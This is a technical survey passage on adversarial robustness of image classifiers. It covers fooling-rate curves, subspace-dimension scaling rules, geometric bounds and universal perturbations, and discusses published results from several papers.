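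The exponent B also depends on the attack. When Cubuk and colleagues pushed each image toward its least likely label in one step, B rose to between 1.8 and 2.5. The distances to the boundary hadn't changed, so a curve that starts out flatter doesn't necessarily mean that fewer inputs lie near the boundary.

Cubuk and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are common because many inputs have a small gap, not because inputs have many dimensions. Their argument explains the straight line better than its slope, which also depends on how quickly a perturbation closes the gap. That speed may well vary with the dimension.

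The size of the gap is also an unreliable guide to distance. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 makes every gap ten times as large but leaves every boundary where it was. The margin avoids this problem because it divides the score by the length of the gradient. According to *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), an attack also changes large gaps by more than small ones, and a network with large gaps on ordinary inputs may not be robust.

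Adversarial training had little effect against the smallest perturbations. At ε = 0.2 on the same pixel scale, all the ImageNet networks that Cubuk and colleagues tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. NASNet-A, which was trained without adversarial examples, lost fewer points than two adversarially trained networks, although adversarial training helped at larger ε. The adversarially trained networks were trained on one-step attacks, which are weaker than PGD.

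Later studies measured distances instead of gaps. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the average ℓ2 distance for MNIST images was nearly twice as large after adversarial training as after standard training. But the average can double just because distant inputs move further away, which leaves the density near zero, and so the initial slope, unchanged. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure distances for a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and found a mean ℓ∞ distance below the ε used in training. DeepFool can overestimate a distance but can't underestimate it, so the true mean may be even smaller.

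The adversarial error that Cubuk and colleagues measured levelled off at large ε. This levelling off can't be a property of the fooling rate itself in the full space, because a large enough perturbation can turn any image into one with a different label. One-step attacks can overshoot, as a fixed vector can when it is too long.

### Crossing curves

The curves of two classifiers can cross, because the slope near zero is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. For example, suppose half the inputs of classifier A lie at distance 0.5 from its boundary and half at distance 3, while all the inputs of classifier B lie at distance 1.5 from its boundary.

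| Budget | Fooling rate of A | Fooling rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

B looks perfectly robust at ε = 1 and completely vulnerable at ε = 2. The average distance is 1.75 for A and 1.5 for B, but ranking the classifiers by this average would hide that half of A's inputs are easier to flip than any of B's.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) use a similar example in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. They also prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the second has lower error at every budget in the second set.

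Real classifiers show the same behaviour. Risse and colleagues ran PGD on five networks with the same architecture and different training methods. These are their errors on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
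| Margin regularisation with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for two norms (MMR-UNIV) | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 but the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. These errors include mistakes on unperturbed images, which may affect where the curves cross. Subtracting the error at 1/255 from the error at 8/255 cancels those mistakes. The increase is 54 percentage points for adversarial training and 30 for the robust loss, so error grows faster with adversarial training over this range.

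Testing at a single budget can also favor a classifier that is robust only up to that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks changed slope at about the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just far enough that many inputs lie slightly more than ε from it. They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported results at only one budget.

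Whether two curves cross can depend on the norm, even for linear classifiers. Suppose A and B in the example are linear classifiers and their distances are ℓ2 distances in 784 dimensions. Suppose also that A has equal weights on all coordinates and B has all its weight on one. Switching to the ℓ∞ norm divides A's distances by 28, to about 0.02 and 0.11, and leaves B's at 1.5. A's fooling rate is then at least as high as B's at every budget, so the curves no longer cross.

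## How do perturbation size and subspace dimension trade off?

An attacker confined to a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space can compensate with larger perturbations. In the linear example, an attack restricted to a random 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space needed a perturbation budget √(784/28) ≈ 5.29 times as large to reach almost the same fooling rate. For trained image classifiers, the required increase seems to be nearly the same under the ℓ2 norm and much larger under the ℓ∞ norm.

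### The shortest flip in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest perturbation that changes an input's predicted label with the shortest one that does so within a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The perturbation restricted to the subspace is about √(d/k) times as long. If k is 1% of d, it is about 10 times as long, which may still be too small to notice in a complex image.

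For a linear classifier, this follows from the typical alignment of √(k/d). Fawzi and colleagues also bound how far the ratio can differ from √(d/k) when there are many labels. Their bound depends on k, on the number of labels and on the accepted chance of failure, but not on d. With 1,000 labels and k = 1,505 (1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet image), the bound implies that the ratio is between 9.2 and 10.9 with a probability of at least 90%.

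A curved boundary needs an extra condition. At each point of the boundary between two labels, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side, and do the same for the other side. Let R be the smallest radius that occurs anywhere on the boundary. The curvature is κ = 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. If an input lies at distance r from the boundary, the theorem requires

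κr ≤ 0.2k/(cd),

where c is a factor above 1 that approaches 1 as k grows. For large k, the ratio then lies between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/k), with high probability. The condition applies to each pair of labels separately, and only to boundaries near the input.

The factor k/d appears in the condition because an attacker restricted to a small subspace has to travel about √(d/k)·r, mostly sideways, to reach the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary of radius R bends away by about s²/(2R), which here is (d/k)r²/(2R). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than (d/k)r. At k/d = 1%, the theorem requires a radius at least 500 times the distance to the boundary.

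When this condition fails, the √(d/k) rule can underestimate the perturbation needed. For the earlier ball of radius 27.5 in 784 dimensions, with k = 28, the condition holds only for distances up to 0.2. An input at distance 0.1 needs a perturbation of about 0.56 in a typical subspace, close to the 0.53 that the rule gives. An input at distance 0.5 needs 4.8, but the rule gives 2.6.

Fawzi and colleagues then measured the ratio on four trained networks, using 1,000 images and a new random subspace for each. They divided each ratio by √(d/k), so a value of 1 means that the rule is exact. These are the means and standard deviations:

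| Network and data | k/d = 1/4 | k/d = 1/16 | k/d = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

For MNIST, 1% of the dimensions is only about 8, and even a perfectly linear classifier with two labels would give 1.11 ± 0.32, so the large spread is not a sign of curvature. For ImageNet, a linear classifier would give 1.00 ± 0.02, so the two VGG networks do depart from linearity, but only by a few percent. Part of that gap may come from the search, which resembles DeepFool and can overestimate distances.

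These results support the √(d/k) rule better than they support the curvature condition. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary instead of computing κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundary was nearly flat except where the regions of three labels meet. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network fails the condition because its boundary has creases, and no ball fits into a crease.

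The rule for distances gives a rule for fooling rates. If the distance along V is √(d/k) times the unrestricted distance for every input, then

FR(V; ε) = FR(ℝ^d; ε√(k/d)).

The fooling-rate curve for a subspace would then be the curve for the full space, stretched horizontally by √(d/k).

### One variable instead of two

Godfrey and colleagues tested this stretching directly and extended it to other norms. The ℓp norm of a perturbation is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), and ℓ∞ is its limit for large p. They found that for p above 1, the success of PGD depends almost entirely on the single quantity

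ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2 and the quantity is ε√(k/d), as before. For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1 and the quantity is εk/d. An attacker who can change 10% of the coordinates therefore needs 3.16 times the ℓ2 budget of an unrestricted attacker, but 10 times the ℓ∞ budget. With 1% of the coordinates, the factors are 10 and 100.

A linear classifier with score w·x − b shows where the exponent comes from. Let S be the set of k coordinates that the attacker may change, and w_S the weights on them. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation δ of these coordinates changes the score by at most ‖w_S‖_q‖δ‖_p, and some perturbation achieves this. The attacker can therefore flip x whenever

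|w·x − b| ≤ ε‖w_S‖_q.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack changes every available coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights in S, so a tenth of the coordinates gives about a tenth of the full effect. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best attack moves the score by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S, so a tenth of the coordinates gives about 1/√10, or 32%, of the full effect.

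For any q, the average of ‖w_S‖_q^q over random choices of S is (k/d)‖w‖_q^q, by the same argument as for squared weights. Godfrey and colleagues take the q-th root and use

‖w_S‖_q ≈ (k/d)^(1/q)‖w‖_q.

Substituting this into the condition for a flip leaves ε(k/d)^(1/q) as the only place where ε and k appear.

This derivation makes two approximations. It treats the q-th root of an average as the average of the q-th roots, which is generally exact only when q = 1, and it replaces a quantity that varies between draws of S with a single typical value. Both approximations introduce little error if k is large and the weight is spread over many coordinates. For weights that resemble Gaussian random numbers, the ℓ∞ sum varies by about 14% between draws of 28 coordinates out of 784, and by only 2% between draws of 1,505 out of 150,528.

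The second approximation fails badly for the one-coordinate classifier described earlier. If the attacker's draw misses the one coordinate the classifier uses, no budget is large enough to fool it. Yet the rule implies that an attacker with 10% of the coordinates can restore the full fooling rate by using a tenfold ℓ∞ budget.

Godfrey and colleagues point out in the published version of their paper that, for norms other than ℓ2, the derivation also assumes that coordinate axes span the subspace. It therefore gives no ℓ∞ rule for uniformly random subspaces, whose directions mix all the coordinates.

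### The curves for three networks

Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For the two smaller networks, they tried 32 values of ε and 32 values of k, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, giving 1,024 combinations. For ImageNet, they could test only 8 values of each, on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

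The curves for different k nearly coincide on all three networks when plotted against εk/d for the ℓ∞ norm or ε√(k/d) for the ℓ2 norm, although they are far apart when plotted against ε. The evidence is visual, and Godfrey and colleagues did not try to identify the function that the curves share. Still, a close match across three networks of such different sizes is hard to attribute to chance.

They also report that success drops markedly only when k/d falls below about 10%. This figure can't be a general constant, because the rule has no threshold in it. Where the drop begins depends on how much budget the attacker has to spare. In the linear Gaussian example, with the alignment set to √(k/d), the fooling rates are:

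| Budget (ℓ2) | All dimensions | 10% of dimensions | 1% of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.29 | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 8% |

At the larger budget, losing 90% of the dimensions hardly matters. At the smaller one, it removes almost two thirds of the successful flips.

The choice of subspaces limits what the experiments can establish. The curves also lined up for uniformly random subspaces, but the experiments tested those only on MNIST and in the ℓ2 norm. All the ImageNet curves are for random coordinates. The ratios that Fawzi and colleagues measured partly fill this gap, because their random subspaces are spanned by independent, uniformly random directions, and two of their networks classify ImageNet images. But they measured the smallest perturbations that change the predicted label, not success rates, and only in the ℓ2 norm.

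If the rule holds, it saves a lot of computation. In the earlier case of an adversary who can reach 50 of 500 input dimensions, an engineer could attack all 500 dimensions and measure the success rate at a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this kind of extrapolation. However, the result applies to 50 randomly chosen dimensions, and the rate for one particular sensor may be far from it.

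### Where pixel limits break the rule

Many robustness tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Under the rule, a perturbation limited to 1% of the coordinates would need a budget of 800/255, or about 3.1, to match this. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the rule must fail here.

A coordinate with value v between 0 and 1 can rise by 1 − v or fall by v. If the attacker is equally likely to need either direction, the coordinate can move ½ on average, whatever v is. On a linear classifier, an attacker who can set 1% of the coordinates to any value in that range therefore moves the score about as far as one who can change every coordinate by up to 0.005, or 1.3/255. To match a budget of 8/255, the first attacker would need to control at least 6% of the coordinates.

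Godfrey and colleagues clip the perturbed images to the allowed range, so their curves for small k must level off as ε grows. These curves can match the full-space curve only at perturbation sizes where clipping has little effect. There may be many such sizes for an ordinarily trained network, because very small perturbations already change most of its labels. For example, matching a change of 1/255 in every coordinate by changing only 1% of them takes a change of 0.39 in each, and many pixels can change that much without being clipped.

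The ℓ2 rule reaches the pixel limits only at much smaller subspace dimensions. Suppose an ImageNet image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from the boundary, roughly what the earlier estimate for CaffeNet implies after rescaling pixel values to between 0 and 1. With 1% of the coordinates, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 2. Spread over 1,505 coordinates, this perturbation typically changes each one by only 0.05.

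### Why the ℓ1 norm is different

For p = 1, q is infinite and (k/d)^(1/q) equals 1, so under the rule, success would not depend on k. An attacker who could change only one random coordinate would do as well as one who could change all of them.

On a linear classifier, an attacker with a limited ℓ1 budget does best to change only the available coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has ℓ1 norm |w·x − b| divided by that absolute weight. The averaging argument no longer applies, because this norm depends on a maximum rather than a sum over coordinates. If all the weights have equal absolute value, k has no effect. Otherwise, the effect of k depends on how much larger the largest of all d absolute weights is than the largest of the k available ones.

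Godfrey and colleagues estimate this by treating the weights as Gaussian random numbers. Let F be the distribution function of the absolute value of a standard Gaussian. The largest of k absolute weights is then near F⁻¹(1 − 1/k), which suggests replacing (k/d)^(1/q) with

F⁻¹(1 − 1/k) / F⁻¹(1 − 1/d).

For MNIST, this gives 0.77 at k = 78 and 0.48 at k = 8. An attacker limited to 10% of the coordinates would need only 1.3 times the ℓ1 budget, and one limited to 1% would need about 2.1 times.

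The measured MNIST curves partly agree with this. When k is a large share of d, they almost coincide without any rescaling, as the original rule predicts. The new formula corrects the curves for the smallest k but overcorrects those in the middle. Limits on pixel values may be one reason. No coordinate can change by more than 1, so using an ℓ1 budget of 10 requires at least ten coordinates, and an attacker limited to eight can't use all of it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which suggests a problem with the search and makes those curves poor evidence about the ℓ1 norm.

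### High-dimensional geometry or local linearity?

Researchers have offered two broad explanations for why small perturbations can change a label. One is that networks are nearly linear around each input, so many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score. The other is that in high-dimensional space, most points in any region lie close to its boundary, regardless of the classifier. Godfrey and colleagues used their measurements to compare the two explanations.

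Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a precise form of the geometric explanation. Suppose the images fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the classifier assigns some label to at most half of it. Let U be the highest density that the images of that class reach anywhere, where 1 is the density of a uniform distribution. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

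1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds all the points within a given distance of it. The points with other labels fill at least half the cube, so the points more than ε away from them, which are the only safe ones, have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The class has density at most U, so the safe fraction of its images is at most U times this volume. With U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class's images are within ε of a point with another label in any dimension, although the diagonal of the cube is 388 long for ImageNet.

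The dimension does not appear in this formula, nor in the version for any other p of 2 or more. Godfrey and colleagues substitute k for the input dimension. The theory then predicts that success under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms doesn't depend on k, but the experiments show a strong dependence. Godfrey and colleagues decline to call this a contradiction, because the theorem is a lower bound built from several inequalities and was meant to prove that flips exist.

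Their caution also seems right for another reason. An attacker who can change only k coordinates moves each image within a k-dimensional slice of the cube, and the theorem applies to that slice only if the image's label fills at most half of it. When k is small, one label may fill the whole slice, so that no perturbation within it changes the label. The geometric theorem therefore does not determine how ε and k trade off, while the linear argument gives the correct exponent for both norms.

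Under the ℓ∞ norm, the geometric bound is weak even with full access. At ε = 8/255 and U = 1, the formula gives about −4, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved much, because some regions grow almost as slowly as it allows. For example, if a classifier splits the cube in half using a single coordinate, a perturbation of size ε can only fool it at points within ε of the split. A bound for all classifiers must hold for this one too. The linear explanation can give a stronger guarantee because it assumes that the weight is spread over many coordinates.

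Explaining why the unrestricted distances are so short requires comparing classifiers with different input dimensions d. The matching curves do not explain it, because the curves for different k could still line up just as well if every image were 100 times as far from the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the length of the image. A perturbation of length ε on the small image becomes one of length bε on the large image, and the length of the image also grows by a factor of b. Ordinary training nevertheless produced networks that were easier to fool on the larger digits. With adversarial training, the perturbation size needed to reach a given fooling rate roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as predicted. They conclude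 that the data matter more than the dimension, since a network for 56 × 56 digits, with 3,136 dimensions, was much harder to fool than one for CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072.

Real photographs gain detail at higher resolution, unlike images enlarged by duplicating pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* therefore starts from large images and shrinks them, and uses 192 trained networks. As resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about 6-fold for photographs of food and more than 20-fold for AI-generated images.

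These figures fall between two simple predictions for a 39-fold increase in the number of dimensions. If U stayed fixed, the geometric bound would keep the ℓ2 budget constant, so the squared change per pixel would fall 39-fold. If the extra pixels were just copies, the budget could grow 6.25-fold and the change per pixel would stay the same. Converted to ℓ2 length, the measured budgets grew about 2.6-fold for the food photographs and 1.3-fold for the AI-generated images.

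However, the assumption of a fixed U is far from true. The same study enclosed each class of images in a box and estimated the box's volume. For food photographs at 96 × 96 pixels, the average result implies a U of at least e^60,000. The geometric bound would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 85% of the cube's diagonal. The estimate is rough because most of the images in each box were altered copies of a few hundred originals, but no plausible correction would make the bound useful.

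In a newer geometric argument, the network is random instead of the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality on the group of rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth. Like the results of Dohmatob and colleagues for random weights, this result does not cover trained networks.

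## How much higher is the fooling rate in a well-chosen subspace?

The average fooling rate over random subspaces can be low even when a few directions fool most inputs. In the linear example, an attacker who perturbs inputs only along the weight vector w can fool as many of them as one who uses all 784 dimensions. Drawing more random subspaces would make the average more precise, but almost certainly none of them would contain w, which an attacker with access to the gradient can find in one step.

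A neural network has a different gradient at every input. Whether perturbations from a small subspace can fool the network on most inputs depends largely on how much those gradients have in common.

### Directions that many gradients share

Dohmatob and colleagues measure this with a matrix of gradient directions. In its simplest form it is

M = E[η(X) η(X)ᵀ | X ∈ C′],

where η(x) is the gradient direction at x, with length 1. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th coordinates of η. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀMu is the average of (u·η(X))², which is the mean squared alignment of the line along u.

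An eigenvector of M is a direction that M scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared alignment of the line along its eigenvector. The eigenvalues add up to 1 because every η(x) has length 1.

Let s_k be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, and let V be the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors. The mean squared alignment of V is s_k, the highest of any k-dimensional subspace. For a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace, the expected value is k/d.

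Dohmatob and colleagues prove that for any α below √s_k, V is adversarially (α, δ)-viable with

δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

The proof is short. Let Z = ‖Π_V η(X)‖ be the alignment at a random positive input, which lies between 0 and 1. Then

1{Z ≥ α} ≥ (Z² − α²)/(1 − α²).

If Z is below α, the left side is 0 and the right side is negative. Otherwise the left side is 1 and the right side is at most 1. Averaging over the positive inputs turns Z² into s_k, so

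P(Z ≥ α | X ∈ C′) ≥ (s_k − α²)/(1 − α²) = 1 − δ.

The averaging step needs M exactly as defined above. Dohmatob and colleagues call their matrix a covariance matrix, and in their experiments they subtract the mean gradient direction before computing it. This can remove the direction an attacker needs. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its centred matrix is zero, while M has the eigenvalue 1 in the direction w. The theorem still holds with the centred matrix, because the mean squared alignment of V is at least the sum of that matrix's top k eigenvalues, but the guarantee can be much weaker.

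### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose s_k = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Then δ = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, so at least a third of the positive inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A third is the best possible lower bound here, because a third of the inputs could have an alignment of 1 and the rest an alignment just below 0.5.

If the boundary is nearly flat, an input with an alignment of 0.5 needs a perturbation twice as long as the shortest one that changes its label, compared with about 5.3 times as long in a typical random subspace with k = 28 and d = 784.

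The other two thirds of the inputs may be out of reach, though. Lowering α doesn't help much, because δ never falls below 1 − s_k. Suppose half of the positive inputs have gradients that lie entirely in V, and the gradients of the other half are at right angles to V. Suppose also that the classifier is linear around each input and that the margins have the same distribution as in the linear Gaussian example. With k = 28 and d = 784, the fooling rates are:

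| Subspace | ε = 1 | ε = 5.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 28 eigenvectors, s_k = 0.5 | 34% | 50% |
| Average over random subspaces | 15% | 67% |

The eigenvectors do better than a random subspace at the small budget and worse at the large one. They maximise the mean squared alignment with the gradients, not the fooling rate. A random subspace is slightly aligned with nearly every gradient, which is enough to fool the classifier when the budget is large.

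The lower bounds on the fooling rate also subtract δ, so they are useful only if s_k is close to 1. In this example, with s_k = 0.5, they guarantee nothing at ε = 1 for any choice of α. If s_k were 0.95, the bound with α = 0.8 would guarantee a fooling rate of at least 44%.

### Testing the top eigenvector

Dohmatob and colleagues tested a universal perturbation on the two-layer ReLU networks and the LeNet from their random-subspace experiments. For each network, they computed gradient directions at 1,000 random examples and used the top eigenvector of the directions' centred matrix to perturb a separate test set. The largest eigenvalue was always far above the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with ε and stayed above the predicted lower bound. They plot the eigenvalues as a histogram but don't state s_k, so readers can't calculate δ from the published results.

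The two-layer networks are an easy case because they have 784 inputs but only 100 hidden units, each of which responds to a single weighted sum of the inputs. Every gradient is therefore a combination of the same 100 weight vectors, so s_100 equals 1. An attacker confined to those 100 directions has the same fooling rate as one who can use all 784. LeNet is a better test because its structure doesn't force its gradients into so few directions.

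Computing the eigenvalues from a sample of gradients also overestimates the largest ones. If the gradients pointed in random directions in 784 dimensions, all the true eigenvalues would be 1/784, but the largest one computed from 1,000 gradients would be about 3.6 times that. The problem is worse for ImageNet. Any 1,000 gradients lie in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, so the computed s_1000 would be 1 for every network. Measuring the alignment on gradients that weren't used to find the subspace avoids this error. The fooling rates of Dohmatob and colleagues don't have this error because they come from separate test inputs.

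### Singular vectors of hidden layers

On ImageNet, the best evidence for such directions comes from a related method. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a vector that strongly disturbs one of a network's hidden layers on many images at once. For a small perturbation v, the output of the layer changes by about J(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each output of the layer changes with each input coordinate. They maximised

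Σ_j ‖J(x_j)v‖_q^q

over a batch of images x_j, under a limit on the ℓp norm of v. The solution is a (p, q)-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians.

They used q = 10 and limited the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to 10 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255. Storing the stacked Jacobian for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes for one layer of the network VGG-19. They avoided this with a power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose and rescales the result. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing the Jacobian. Each step sets every pixel value of the perturbation to the ℓ∞ limit, either positive or negative.

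Khrulkov and Oseledets computed the vectors from 64 images and tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The best layer gave a fooling rate of 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50. With only 16 images, the rate for VGG-19 was still 56%. The iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 78.3% on VGG-16 at the same perturbation budget, but used 10,000 images. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that this algorithm needs about 3,000 images to match their rates.

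These are fixed-vector fooling rates, so the line through each vector has a subspace fooling rate at least as high. A one-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input space is therefore enough to fool VGG-19 on at least 60% of images.

Dohmatob and colleagues inaccurately describe this method as taking the top eigenvector of their gradient matrix. The two methods coincide only if the layer is the final score, p and q are both 2, and all the gradients have the same length. The hidden-layer results therefore support the idea that images share sensitive directions, but they don't test the eigenvector theorem.

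How strongly a perturbation disturbs a hidden layer also imperfectly predicts how often it changes the label. On VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50%, while another had a singular value of 1,166 and a fooling rate of 52%. Layers closer to the input tended to give better perturbations. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2025) later adapted the method to find sparse singular vectors, in which most coordinates are zero.

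### Directions in which the boundary curves

Gradients describe only the slope of the score, and a direction with little slope can still lead out of a decision region if the boundary curves around the input, as a sphere curves around the points inside it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, prove one theorem for locally flat boundaries and another for curved ones. Both assume that every input lies at distance 1 from the boundary.

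In the flat case, suppose the shortest flips of all inputs lie in one m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector v of length at most √(em)/δ, where e is about 2.718, changes the label of all but a fraction δ of inputs, if the attacker may choose between adding and subtracting v. In the curved case, suppose the boundary bends around the inputs with curvature at least κ in the directions of an m-dimensional subspace. Then one fixed vector of length at most

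√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

fools all but a fraction δ of inputs, with no choice of sign. With m = 50, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the flat theorem allows a length of 117 and the curved theorem a length of 6.6. Both are upper limits on the length needed, so the true difference may be smaller.

To find such a subspace, they used a LeNet network and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. At the boundary point nearest to each image, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends there. They averaged these matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They then drew random vectors from the subspace these span, each a fifth as long as ordinary random noise must be to fool most images. When the subspace had few enough dimensions, these vectors fooled nearly 85% of the validation images. Their earlier algorithm for universal perturbations had a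 similar fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images.

The result is consistent with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that boundaries are nearly flat along random directions. The boundary is flat along most directions, so the few along which it curves contribute very little to an average over random subspaces.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also drew random vectors from a subspace built from the directions of the shortest perturbations that change the label, and these fooled fewer images. They conclude that curvature is the main cause of vulnerability to universal perturbations. The comparison supports this for shared random vectors on LeNet. It doesn't show which subspace is better for an attacker who sees each input, because that attacker would choose the most useful direction instead of a random one.

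### Subspaces found without the classifier's gradients

An attacker without access to the gradients can still choose a better subspace than a random one, because low-frequency patterns are the same for every classifier and can be chosen in advance. The low-frequency attack described earlier used 1/64 of the dimensions, and its perturbations had about three times the squared length of those in the unrestricted attack. On a linear classifier, this would mean that about a third of the gradient's squared length lies in the low-frequency subspace, about 21 times the share in a random subspace of the same size. This estimate assumes that both attacks found the shortest perturbations that change the label.

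An attacker can also learn a subspace from another network. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the gradients of a reference model. It then confines the random trial directions of existing attacks to patterns that the autoencoder can produce. One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, sees only the predicted label. These are its fooling rates on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images per network, at an ℓ2 budget of 2, for one version of the method:

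| Network | Original attack | With learned patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 61% | 80% |
| EfficientNet | 49% | 69% |

Restricting the allowed perturbations can never raise the true fooling rate. The original attack must therefore have missed many flips within the budget, and the learned patterns made them easier to find. The table shows how useful the patterns are to a search with limited information, not the fooling rate of a subspace. The patterns also don't strictly form a subspace, because the autoencoder is nonlinear.

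A linear subspace might work about as well as an autoencoder. In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) compressed 375 printed-style patterns that hide people from an object detector. Reconstructions from 64 principal components lowered the detector's average precision from 0.96 to 0.70. Reconstructions from two autoencoders lowered it to 0.73 and 0.72, and the original patterns lowered it to 0.57. However, the comparison is uneven because the autoencoders compressed each pattern to two numbers rather than 64.

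### Low rank at one image and across images

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* argues for its claim of low rank as follows. A classifier with C labels has C scores, so the gradients of those scores at an image span at most C dimensions. If the scores are linear near the image, the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label lies in that span.

This holds at each image separately and doesn't imply that different images share a subspace. The classifier whose negative region is a ball is a counterexample. It has only one score, so its gradient at any input spans a single dimension. But the gradient at x points along x, so if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, every eigenvalue of M is 1/d and no subspace has a higher mean squared alignment than a random one.

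The paper's measurements of rank also concern single images. Each colour channel of a perturbation is a matrix of pixels, and keeping only the largest 20% of its singular values raised the median ℓ2 length needed for a flip by 7%, from 2.27 to 2.44. The perturbations therefore have a fairly simple spatial structure. But a 224 × 224 matrix with 45 nonzero singular values still has about 18,000 free parameters, 36% of the original number, and each image can use different patterns. The success of the learned patterns is better evidence of shared directions, because the autoencoder learned them from other images and another network.

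### The SimBA figure

Dohmatob and colleagues cite a figure of 1,665 random coordinates for SimBA. This is probably the number of queries, since they use it to show how few queries such attacks need. SimBA moves one random coordinate at a time up or down and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident in its label. Each coordinate takes one or two queries, so 1,665 queries would cover about 830 to 1,665 coordinates.

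The correction would make the subspace smaller, which strengthens the point that flips exist in few dimensions. But if 1,665 is an average, some images needed many more coordinates, and the 98.6% success rate cited with it is not the fooling rate for any single k. SimBA also chooses its coordinates at random, so its success is evidence about random subspaces, not well-chosen ones.

### What to report beside the mean

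Two classifiers with similar averages can be vulnerable in very different ways, so a paper should also report the spread of the fooling rate between subspaces and an upper quantile, such as the rate that only 1% of draws exceed. Even these can miss the best subspace. The table shows two linear classifiers with d = 784 and k = 28:

| | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Best subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
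| Any weights, uniform subspaces, ε = 1 | 15% | 18% | 19% | 68% |
| All weight on one coordinate, random coordinates, ε = 5.29 | 3.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

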